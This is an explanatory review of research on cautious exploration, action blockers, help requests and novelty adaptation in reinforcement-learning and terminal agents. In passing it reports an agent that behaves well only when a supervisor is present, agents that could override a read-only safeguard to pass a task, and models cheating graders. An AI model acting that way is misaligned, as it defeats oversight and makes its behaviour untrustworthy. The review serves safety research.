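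In the other experiments, too, the cautious agents did not avoid everything new. The cautious car slowed down, and the cautious gardener kept watering ordinary plants in the half of the room where it had never seen a reward. In the image task, even the most cautious agent confidently read the letter O as a zero. That last result points to the problem of too little caution. A new object makes this kind of agent cautious only if its models disagree about the object, so it trusts any unfamiliar object they happen to agree about.

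An agent that never touches the tile never learns what it does, so its caution can keep reducing its reward. Suppose the two-in-ten estimate of harm is right and one crossing settles the question. Over ten episodes, always taking the detour earns 20. Crossing once and then choosing the better route earns 60 if the tile is harmless and −4 + 9 × 2 = 14 if it isn't, which averages 50.8. Always taking the detour is therefore much worse, provided that −10 accounts for all the harm of a mistake. If crossing could destroy the robot or injure someone, that figure would omit most of the harm.

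Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, show that caution and learning can be compatible in a simpler setting. Their agent faces a series of separate decisions and can abstain from any of them. It commits only within a trusted region, where the evidence so far doesn't establish harm. Under their conditions, its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. But the proof assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, an assumption that a distribution shift violates. It also doesn't cover sequences of moves like those in a gridworld.

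Neither Lavaland nor the driving and watering tests include a new object that the agent should use, such as NovelGym's chest of ingredients. These tests count contacts with lava, collisions and waterings of unfamiliar plants, and an overly timid agent can score as well on these measures as an appropriately careful one. A fairer test would mix harmful and useful new objects and score the true return. If both kinds looked equally unfamiliar, no planning rule could do well from old data alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the posterior to be most valuable for deciding what to ask the designer.

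## Do blocked actions and requests for help prevent harm?

Planning for the worst case protects an agent only from harm that at least one of its reward models predicts. Designers can instead leave the agent's planning unchanged and add a safeguard, such as a program that blocks dangerous moves or a rule that hands control to someone more capable. These safeguards also depend on learned signals, so they can fail by responding to the wrong thing or too late.

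### Unseen grids with familiar lava

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, tested simple safeguards on 5-by-5 boards with walls, one lava cell and one goal cell. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, for a reward of 1, or enters the lava, for a reward of -1. If it does neither within 50 steps, the episode ends with a reward of 0. Each agent trained on between 1 and 1,000 layouts, then attempted each unseen layout once, without further learning. The unseen layouts came from the same distribution as the training layouts, so they rearranged familiar objects and contained no new object types.

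The main comparison covered four ways of choosing a move:

- A single DQN takes the move with the highest estimated value.
- Nine separately trained DQNs average their estimates, and the agent takes the move with the highest average.
- A single DQN proposes moves and a second network, the blocker, can reject them.
- The nine averaged DQNs propose moves and the blocker can reject them.

To train the blocker, Kenton and colleagues stored the states and actions from the DQN's training, labelled each pair by whether the agent entered the lava, and fitted a classifier to the labels. During a test, the blocker rejects any move it rates as more than 50% likely to be catastrophic. The agent then tries its next-best move. If the blocker rejects every move, the episode ends.

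The single DQN still entered the lava on some unseen boards, even after performing almost perfectly on 1,000 training boards. Averaging, blocking and their combination all reduced these failures, even with very few training boards, but none eliminated them. Kenton and colleagues plot the rates as curves without listing values. For the version in which the agent uncovers the map as it moves, the axes are marked from 0 to 9% for boards that ended in lava and from 25 to 75% for solved boards. If an agent entered lava on 3% of new boards, it would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 100 boards.

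The failures that remain after 1,000 training boards more likely come from new combinations of walls, lava and goal than from unfamiliar lava positions. A 5-by-5 board has 25 cells, so lava had appeared in each available cell at least 40 times on average. Hidden lava is not the main explanation either, because catastrophe rates were similar when the agent could see the whole map.

Averaging helps when only a few networks make a given mistake. Suppose moving left leads into lava and all nine networks value the safe move up at 0.5. Eight value moving left at −0.9 and one at +0.9. An agent using only that last network would enter the lava, but the average for moving left is −0.7, so the ensemble goes up. Kenton and colleagues show a real case like this, in which one of the nine networks rated the fatal move highest.

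The researchers also tested a majority vote, which ignores the size of each network's estimate. Suppose there is lava to the agent's left. If five networks estimate the value of moving left at 0.6 and four estimate it at −0.9, the vote sends the agent into the lava. The average is about −0.07, so an agent that uses the average avoids it. Neither rule helps if most networks share a large error.

### The price of a false block

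When there were more than 100 training boards, the single DQN solved fewer unseen boards with a blocker than without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker may reject too many safe moves.

A single false block can leave the tested agent stuck, because the agent always takes its highest-valued permitted move and the same position always produces the same block. If the blocker wrongly rejects a step through the only gap in a wall, the agent can't get through on a later attempt and may walk back and forth until time runs out. Kenton and colleagues count this as an acceptable failure, unlike entering the lava.

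Whether a blocker is worth using depends on how much harm a lava contact does compared with an unsolved board. For example, if a blocker cut lava contacts from 4% to 1% of boards but also cut solved boards from 75% to 65%, it would prevent 3 lava contacts and lose 10 successes per 100 boards. It would be worth using if one lava contact did more harm than about 3.3 unsolved boards. That would easily be true if a lava contact represented a fire or an injury, but it might not be if it only meant restarting a cheap robot.

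The Oxford machine-learning group's own account of the work (OATML, 2019) reports that the modifications did not reduce the share of solved boards, but in the workshop paper the blocker did reduce it when used on its own. Combining the blocker with averaging may avoid much of this loss, since better move proposals give the blocker fewer dangerous moves to reject.

A blocker trained this way would be poor protection against a new object type. Its training examples of harm all involve lava, and most of its other examples are safe moves. None of them show what happens when the agent steps on an unfamiliar tile, so the blocker would probably allow the step unless the tile looked like lava. A researcher could label unfamiliar tiles as dangerous by default, but the blocker would then keep the agent away from useful new objects too.

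### A warning after take-off

On these boards, the agent can avoid lava until its last move. Lava is harder to avoid in CoinRun, the side-scrolling video game from the goal tests. OATML explains that a jump can take about five steps to land in lava and that the agent cannot change its landing point in mid-air. By the last step before contact, every action leads into the lava, so a blocker would have to reject the jump itself rather than check one move at a time.

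Kenton and colleagues trained ensembles of five PPO agents on CoinRun and tested them on unseen levels with the usual kinds of object. Averaging across the ensemble did not significantly reduce catastrophes. OATML suspects that the ensemble's successive choices were inconsistent. One agent might stop before a pit, while another takes a full run-up and jumps over it. Either plan works if followed throughout, but a mixture might slow the agent down before it jumps, so that it lands in the lava. This can happen in CoinRun because the agent has momentum, whereas each move on the small boards takes effect at once.

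The five agents' value estimates were more useful as a warning. To predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a set number of steps, Kenton and colleagues used a score that combined the estimates' mean and standard deviation with adjustable weights. One agent's very low estimate can be hard to detect from the mean alone, but it raises the standard deviation.

The experiment used one run on each of 1,000 test levels to compare warnings one step and ten steps ahead. For agents trained on only 10 levels, the spread improved one-step prediction beyond what the mean achieved. It helped less over ten steps, and less again for agents trained on 200 levels. Catastrophes were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

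The jump could explain the difference between the two windows. Just before landing, the agent is above the lava, and whether it dies is nearly settled. Ten steps earlier, it may still be on the ground, and whether it dies depends on a move it hasn't made yet, so the value functions have to predict the agent's future moves as well as the physics. With more training levels, the five agents have probably learned more similar policies and estimates, so their disagreement adds less to the mean. Kenton and colleagues did not test that explanation.

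Harm is easiest to predict one step ahead, but a warning that late is of little use against a bad jump. It arrives about four steps after take-off, when a human supervisor can no longer change the outcome. To prevent the fall, the warning must come at least five steps before landing. A one-step warning could still help when the agent is about to walk off an edge. Tests should therefore measure both how often an alarm precedes harm and how often someone could still have acted on it.

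### Requests at the far wall

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask for help when the coin was no longer at the right-hand end. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing otherwise. The expert was a second PPO agent, trained on levels with displaced coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

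Whether the agent asked for help depended on how confident it was in its next action. Trinh and colleagues tested five measures of confidence, including the probability of the agent's most likely action and the entropy of its action probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. Over 1,000 levels, the agent did better with each measure than with no help, even when it asked very rarely. Results did not differ significantly between the five measures.

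The timing of the requests was much less encouraging, because the agent asked for help mostly after it reached the far wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may detect that the coin is missing and that the level has not ended. A simpler possible explanation is that successful training runs ended as soon as the agent reached the coin at the wall, so it had little experience of being there while the game continued. In the middle of a level, moving right had always brought it closer to the reward during training.

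Low confidence therefore signals that the agent has no well-practised next move, not that it is unsure of its goal. An agent can pass the coin with high confidence because training gave it a clear route to the proxy goal. A timer that went off when a level lasted unusually long could trigger much the same request for help at the wall, without any information about the coin.

The total number of requests supports this reading. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from training data, so a threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence triggers requests on 20% of training steps. On the changed levels, where the coin had been moved, it triggered them on very close to 20% of steps, so a supervisor could not have told from the frequency of requests that anything was different.

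Late help was still useful because walking past a coin does no lasting damage, and the expert can lead the agent back to it, at least if the agent keeps asking for help.

### Why random requests did so well

Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, a method that compresses familiar observations into a small region and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. It did better than action confidence when it used the agent's internal features, but only barely better with the raw image. The coin occupies few pixels, which may explain the weak image result. Even with internal features, the requests for help showed no connection to the coin's appearance.

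An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the confidence measures and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Asking at random detects nothing, but it spreads requests over the whole level, so some help comes early enough to be useful. If the agent asks on 20% of steps and spends ten steps near the coin, it has an 89% chance of receiving at least one expert action there, and receives two on average. An agent that asks only at the wall receives none near the coin.

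Trinh and colleagues trained two request rules directly on the changed levels, which a designer usually can't do, to find out how much better such a rule could be. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. The table shows how often the agent asked for help under each rule.

| Input to the request rule | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
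|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The image-based rule had learned to trigger requests for help in response to the coin. The other rule triggered them near ledges, where many coins happened to lie and where the expert could choose a good landing. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. In training, the coin predicted nothing that the wall didn't already predict, so PPO did little to make the network encode it.

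This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since a rule that does well near ledges gains less from using the coin. A stronger test would be to train a simple classifier to detect the coin from the internal features. If the classifier failed, no alarm built on those features could respond to the coin, whatever its threshold.

### A benchmark for handing over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, 23 methods and more than 2,600 request rules. At every step, a rule gives control either to the trained agent, called the novice, or to an expert. The designer chooses the rule without access to the expert or the test tasks.

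Each step under expert control lowers the score by α times the expert's average reward per step, where α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, an average of 0.2. With α = 0.5, each expert step lowers the score by 0.1, so handing over the whole episode scores 10 − 5 = 5. A novice that earns the same 10 points with only ten steps of help scores 10 − 1 = 9. Danesh and colleagues repeat the test with several values of α and use the area under the resulting curve.

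To choose an alarm threshold without an expert, the researchers use the trained novice in place of the expert and a less trained version in place of the novice. They then select the threshold that works best for this pair on the training tasks. Rules chosen this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. Choosing rules with access to the true test conditions improved results little in most environments.

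The rehearsal is limited because a half-trained agent hesitates in places that further training would make familiar, while an agent that misgeneralises can be fully trained and confident, so the two may need different alarms. The method also requires an estimate of how badly the novice will do on the test tasks, and Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they couldn't build a half-trained agent with roughly the right level of skill. Their results may therefore be somewhat better than a designer would get without that estimate.

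No method came first in more than three environments, and requesting help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. The count of first places can mislead, because there were 23 methods and only 19 first places. The gap between the methods and an "oracle", a rule trained on the test tasks with the expert present, is more informative.

| Environments | What changes for the test | Results against the oracle |
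|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (3) | Size and layout of boards with familiar objects | Simple confidence rules match or nearly match it on the key-and-door and lava-gap boards |
| Procgen video games (11) | Harder levels | Confidence rules match it in one climbing game; large gaps in several others |
| CLIPort, a simulated robot arm (5) | New object shapes and colour combinations | Even the weakest oracle scores 13.7% to 40.3% higher than the best other method |

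The robot tasks are the only ones here with unfamiliar kinds of object, and no request rule came close to the oracle on any of them. That fits the concern that alarms respond poorly to new objects. But these tasks also involve camera images, written instructions and precise movement, so the poor results can't be attributed to the new objects alone. Adding a new object to the MiniGrid boards would test its effect without these other difficulties.

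Confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Oracles that received the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 than those that received only the novice's features or action probabilities. As in CoinRun, an agent trained to act alone doesn't necessarily learn features that reveal when it needs help.

### How long should the expert stay in control?

Requests for one step of help don't suit a jump that takes five steps, and no human supervisor could take over and hand back control many times a second. Two designs from 2026 keep the helper in control for longer.

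*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving agent with a learned danger score that the researchers call "fear". When the score passes an adaptive threshold, an expert policy takes over for a short period, even if the score drops immediately. The agent also learns from the expert's actions, giving the most weight to those that its own critic scores well above the action the agent would have taken.

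That weighting could be a weakness under goal misgeneralisation. A critic that assigns high value to reaching the far wall would estimate no advantage for the expert's detour to the coin, so the agent would learn least from the actions that could correct its goal. Equal weights would avoid this, but the agent would train more on unimportant moves.

*Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot manipulation. A general controller acts by default, and specialists trained for particular phases of a task can take over and hand back control repeatedly. The system uses a rule from an earlier method, LazyDAgger, which sets different conditions for starting and ending a takeover. For example, if the danger scores are 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69, control switches at every step with a single threshold of 0.7. It switches only once if the specialist takes over above 0.7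 and returns control only below 0.5.

Longer takeovers let the expert act coherently, but the expert must still take over early enough. If the agent is already in mid-air when the expert takes control, the agent will land in the lava even if the expert keeps control for ten steps.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

An agent can't learn everything by trial and error when some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two unknown actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so trying the wrong one even once ruins the rest of the run. Without outside information, no algorithm can guarantee the right choice.

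Plaut and colleagues' agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but when a state is too far from those it knows, it asks a mentor to demonstrate what to do there. They prove that, under their assumptions, both the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. They compare the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same start, so the agent gets no credit for acting sensibly after a disaster that the mentor would have avoided.

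The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on total loss over T steps grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Dividing by T gives an average that falls as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). To halve it, the agent needs 2^(2n + 2) times as many steps, which is 64 times for n = 2 and about 4 million times for n = 10. This is a worst-case bound, and an agent on a well-structured board could learn much faster.

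The proof also assumes that knowledge transfers between nearby states and becomes less reliable with distance. Someone has to choose a distance measure for which this holds. If the agent used the CoinRun network's internal features, and those features omit the coin, a level with a displaced coin would appear close to the training levels and the agent wouldn't ask the mentor for help. A distance based on raw pixels would reflect the coin's position, but might put a deadly green tile close to a harmless green goal. The mentor's advice is useful only if the distance grows with the differences that matter for safety.

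## What do gridworld results show about deployed agents?

Most of the agents in these tests are small networks on small boards. Leike and colleagues work at that scale because the learning problem is very simple and few other factors can distort the result. They also argue that the tests serve as a minimal check, since an algorithm that fails on a board of at most 10 by 10 cells probably won't behave safely in a setting that is much harder to test.

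### What a pass and a failure are worth

Invented numbers can illustrate what a gridworld check shows about safety in deployment. Suppose 20 of 100 algorithms would be safe in deployment, and the check fails 10% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. Then 2 safe and 24 unsafe algorithms fail, so a failure raises the probability that an algorithm is unsafe from 80% to 92%. Of the 74 that pass, 18 are safe, so a pass raises the probability of safety only from 20% to 24%. A pass would be much stronger evidence of safety if the check failed 90% of the unsafe algorithms, because only 26 algorithms would then pass, and 69% of them would be safe.

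A failure's value as evidence that an algorithm is unsafe depends on how often safe algorithms also fail. Suppose 80 of 100 algorithms are unsafe, and the board is so narrow that safe and unsafe algorithms both fail 30% of the time. The test then produces 30 failures, 24 of them from unsafe algorithms. That is 80%, the same share as before the test, so a failure provides no information about whether an algorithm is safe.

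A capable agent could also pass because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike and colleagues point out that a test environment usually differs noticeably from the real one, and they compare this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions measurement. On one of their boards, a coin flip determines whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can observe the result. Stepping on a yellow tile is penalised only when the supervisor is there. An agent that maximises reward may therefore avoid the tile under supervision and cross it otherwise, so its supervised episodes are poor evidence of how it behaves unsupervised.

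The argument is also about algorithms, which the researcher trains from scratch on each board. Many deployed agents are now language models that have already been trained on large amounts of text, so putting one on a board tests that particular model rather than the method that produced it.

### Failures that other inputs or training could remove

Some gridworld failures have causes that would also affect much larger agents. For example, DreamerV2 failed to discover that lava had become safe because it never went near the lava, and a larger network would not help an agent that does the same.

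Other failures depend more on the experimental setup. The lava agents of Leike and colleagues trained on a single layout, and in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure to collect it. The way objects are encoded can also matter. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues study Atari agents that receive a separate binary grid for each kind of detected object, much like the planes described earlier. Without further learning, these agents were substantially more robust to controlled visual changes than agents that see only pixels, and they remained competitive on the unaltered games. Adding the object grids to the raw pixels also improved robustness and reduced the experience the agents needed.

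That result concerns altered appearances, which an agent should usually ignore, but ignoring the difference may be a mistake when the object is of a new type. An object detector with no grid for the new type could leave the object out of the object-based input. The combined version would still include the object's pixels, although the network might not respond to them.

Gangloff and Hůla (2026) found in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* that broader training has to cover the right combinations. They used puzzles on 6-by-6 grids, where each row and column must contain each digit from 1 to 6 once. Each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. For example, one rule requires every digit in row 6 to be three higher than the digit in the same column of row 1, wrapping around from 6 to 1. They trained a network of about 1.1 million parameters on 500 worlds with 2,000 puzzles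 each. The network learned from correct solutions and took no actions, so the result is evidence about handling new rules, not about reinforcement learning.

The researchers compared three versions of the input. One contained only the puzzle, another added a coded description of the extra rules, and the third added two solved puzzles from the same world. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the network filled in every cell correctly.

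| What was new in the test | Puzzle only | With rule description | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of familiar rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Pairs of rules that never occurred together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had occurred together in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with parts that had never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

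In the last row, training included rules linking pairs of rows and other rules about columns, but no rule linking two columns. When the network was then tested on such a rule, with a correct description in symbols it already knew, it scored 17.5 percentage points lower than with no description. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that it had come to rely on the descriptions and had never learned to infer rules from the grid. When they hid the description in half of the training examples, the score rose from 34.6% to 58.8%. The score on new combinations of familiar rules fell slightly, from 98.3% to 96.5%.

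A similar problem could affect an agent whose input includes an entry for a new object, as in NovelGym, because the network may not be able to use that entry. However, Gangloff and Hůla tested only one type of network and did not compare it with language models, which might use descriptions quite differently.

### How deployment differs from the boards

Five differences affect how far a gridworld result carries over:

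- The designers choose the objects. They know which tile is new because they wrote the list. Nobody has an equivalent list of everything a language model met in training.
- Usually only one thing changes. In deployment, a new tool may arrive on the same day as a new password policy and a slower network.
- The researcher knows the truth, including the step at which each anomaly in OOD-RL-Bench began.
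- Episodes reset, so damage in one doesn't carry over to the next. In deployment, a deleted file may stay deleted.
- The networks are small and start with random weights. They know nothing about lava except what the board has taught them.

The first four differences mostly make a gridworld easier than deployment, so passing the test is weaker evidence that an agent will do well once deployed. The last makes the gridworld harder for the agent, which can make a failure less informative about deployment. A small network receives a tile coded 9 only as a number, while a language model that reads the word "lava" can use what it has learned about lava. That knowledge helps unless the designer has made lava safe in the test.

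### Terminal agents in altered environments

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested language models as terminal agents, which work on a computer by typing commands. Their tasks range from simple file processing to machine learning. Some of the five differences are smaller in this study, because the agents have broad prior knowledge and can choose among many tools. Others remain, because each altered task contains one deliberate change that the researchers know about.

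A program called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) creates the changes in several steps:

1. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attempts the original task several times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. AGNI looks for assumptions behind the attempts that the instructions don't state, for example that the agent can write files to a particular directory.
3. It alters the environment so that one assumption fails, perhaps by making the directory read-only. The instructions and the test of success stay the same.
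4. It checks that the original reference solution now fails and that an adapted one works.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task. AGNI keeps the task only if some attempt succeeds, and only if the successful attempts met the change and adapted to it.

The changes affect what the agent observes, what it can do, what it is allowed to do, or how the environment responds. Many change the consequences of an action, as with the key that stops working. None is a reward shift, because the goal and the grading stay the same. The scheme has no separate category for new object types.

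Step 4 also excludes changes that leave the old solution working, such as the addition of a useful new tool. An agent could therefore do well on the test and still miss every shortcut that such changes create. Many gridworld agents missed shortcuts of this kind when lava became safe.

Singh and colleagues evaluated seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, with five attempts per task. GPT-5.5's attempts determined the changes, but the other models encountered them too. Across the three task collections, 90.7% to 99.0% of runs on altered tasks interacted with the changed component, and at most 2.7% succeeded by bypassing it. The tasks were designed to produce this contact, so the rates don't indicate how often a deployed agent would encounter a change in its environment. The high rates do make the results easier to interpret than those of a gridworld test in which an agent may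 never touch the altered object.

Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first collection (Endless Terminals), from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. The table shows each model's results on Endless Terminals and the share of its original success rate that it kept.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% |
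| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% |

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes and more than 12 points worse afterwards. More reasoning before each action often helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning to 61.9% at high, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium.

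The size of the average fall has no direct equivalent in deployment. Singh and colleagues selected the test pairs to cover a range of difficulty and plausibility, and a different selection would give a different average. Using GPT-5.5 to build the tasks could also bias the comparison in either direction. The changes target GPT-5.5's strategies, which puts it at a disadvantage, but AGNI discards any altered task that GPT-5.5 never solves, which favors it.

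Several changes at once could lower success much more than a single change does. On the first collection, one change reduced average success to about 63% of its original level. If three changes each had that effect independently, success would fall from 84.1% to about 22%. But real changes might interact, and Singh and colleagues say their results don't establish how agents cope with several at once.

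### Noticing a change and responding to it

In a further test on Endless Terminals, Singh and colleagues stated the change in the instructions without advising the agent how to handle it. They measured how much of the lost performance this recovered:

recovered share = (success when told − success when not told) / (original success − success when not told)

For example, if success falls from 84% to 53% and telling the agent about the change raises it to 75%, the agent has recovered 22/31 of the loss, or 71%. The seven models recovered 71.7% on average, with a range from 59.2% to 82.1%. An accurate description of the change therefore helped these models a great deal, whereas the small puzzle network did worse when given a correct description of an unfamiliar rule. Broad experience with language may explain the difference, but the two tasks differ in so many ways that the comparison is only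 suggestive.

The 71.7% probably overstates what an alarm could achieve. Before starting, the agent knew exactly what had changed, while an uncertainty score or a prediction error mostly indicates that something is unusual. The other 28% are failures that remained even when the agent had this information.

Singh and colleagues had a judge based on GPT-5.5 label each turn to see where the runs went wrong. The table compares two models that recognised the changes about equally often.

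| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% of runs | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed its cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

After recognising a change, GPT-5.5 nearly always revised its strategy, while Grok-4.20 did so about 59% of the time. If a perfect alarm let Grok-4.20 recognise every change and that rate held, it would revise in about 59% of runs. If it instead recognised changes at its current rate but revised as reliably as GPT-5.5, it would revise in about 77%. Better responses would therefore help Grok-4.20 more than better detection. The labels need some caution because a judge based on GPT-5.5 assessed GPT-5.5 as well as other models.

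The weaker models more often repeated failed approaches and stopped early. On altered tasks, they averaged less than one extra turn, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the three strongest models. A few more attempts may be enough to correct some wrong strategies, provided the first attempt does no lasting damage. The CoinRun agents that asked for help at the far wall also did no lasting damage, but a command that erased a database would.

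The success rates don't separate safe adaptation from unsafe adaptation either. In the read-only example, Singh and colleagues mention restoring write access as one way to adapt. That would be sensible if the directory had become read-only by accident, but if an administrator had locked it to protect the files, the same command would override a safeguard and could still pass the test. AGNI discards altered tasks on which it catches GPT-5.5 cheating the grader, but cheating the grader is a different problem from overriding a safeguard. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that completing a task may involve harmful actions, and suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access limits. Gridworlds with a hidden performance function, like those of Leike and colleagues, already separate safe from unsafe adaptation on a small scale.

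### Practice with altered tasks

If narrow training causes some of these failures, training on altered environments should reduce them. Singh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller language model, using sets of 8,000 tasks. The table shows success rates on Endless Terminals tasks that were not in the training set. All the trained versions learned by reinforcement learning.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
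|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 original tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 tasks, each in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training improved success on both the original and the altered tasks, but success on altered tasks stayed at about a fifth of success on the original ones. When training included altered tasks, with no increase in the total amount of training material, that proportion rose to about half. It reached 59% when the agent labelled each action as carrying out the plan, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

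This suggests that an agent's failure on a changed board may be partly due to its training set. It doesn't show that varied training makes agents robust to change in general, because AGNI produced both the training and the test changes. The gain was much smaller on a different task collection, where success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with training on the paired tasks.

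### Interactive grid games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based grid games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. The designers limit the games to basic concepts, so knowing what the word "lava" means should be little help. People can solve all the games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Failure on an unfamiliar game in March was therefore not evidence of a lasting limit on language models.

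The two September scores come from different harnesses, the programs that pass observations to the model and return its actions to the game. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write notes to keep information. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The table shows Astra's scores on ARC Prize's semi-private games.

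| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the low setting, the same model scored 17.5% or 98.0% depending on how its earlier reasoning carried over. Like the choice between pixels and object grids, this is a reason to attribute results to the whole system, not just the network. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Once GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level with the official harness. The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter score may be closer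 to what users of OpenAI's own tools would get.

Astra also explored efficiently. With the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, out of about 500 members of the public. Astra kept notes on objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand. In a separate test where it could run code, it built solvers for a maze game with moving patrols. During the game, it also wrote its own program to compare its predictions with what it observed, which is the kind of check that the world-model detectors make.

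These results are strong evidence that at least one current system can learn the rules of unfamiliar grid games from little experience, but much weaker evidence about safety. ARC Prize scores levels completed and actions used, so a player that steps on an unknown tile to find out what it does loses an action or perhaps some progress. If the tile stood for an irreversible command, the same efficient experiment could cause the accident the designer wanted to avoid.

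The scores also don't measure uncertainty. Calculating an AUROC would require the model's stated confidence and a set of familiar games on which to count false alarms, but the benchmark doesn't require the model to state its confidence, and every game is meant to be unfamiliar. The benchmark doesn't separately test the swapped-key case, where a rule stops holding after the agent has relied on it for a long time.

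The games are also deterministic, which makes experiments unusually informative. A tile that is harmless once will be harmless again under the same conditions. If a tile instead caused harm on 10% of visits, an agent would need 44 safe visits in a row before the chance of seeing no harm fell below 1%. ARC Prize notes that the games are tightly bounded and have closed-ended rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

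### Evidence from actual use

None of these studies followed an agent through ordinary work. Singh and colleagues say their failure rates apply only to their curated tests and don't show that agents adapt reliably in very long tasks or open-ended deployment.

A field test of a novelty alarm would need an independent record of what changed and when. Logs of software updates could supply part of it, but the test would miss any rule change that wasn't logged, along with any failure of the alarm to detect that change. The test would also have to record whether each alarm came in time to act on, how many alarms were false, and what the agent or its operator did after each alarm.

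Such a test requires many tasks when dangerous changes are rare. If one task in 10,000 involves a dangerous change, observing 50 such changes takes about 500,000 tasks. Even if the alarm detected all 50, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. A researcher can create 50 changes in a gridworld in an afternoon, so it makes sense to look for an alarm's obvious faults there first.
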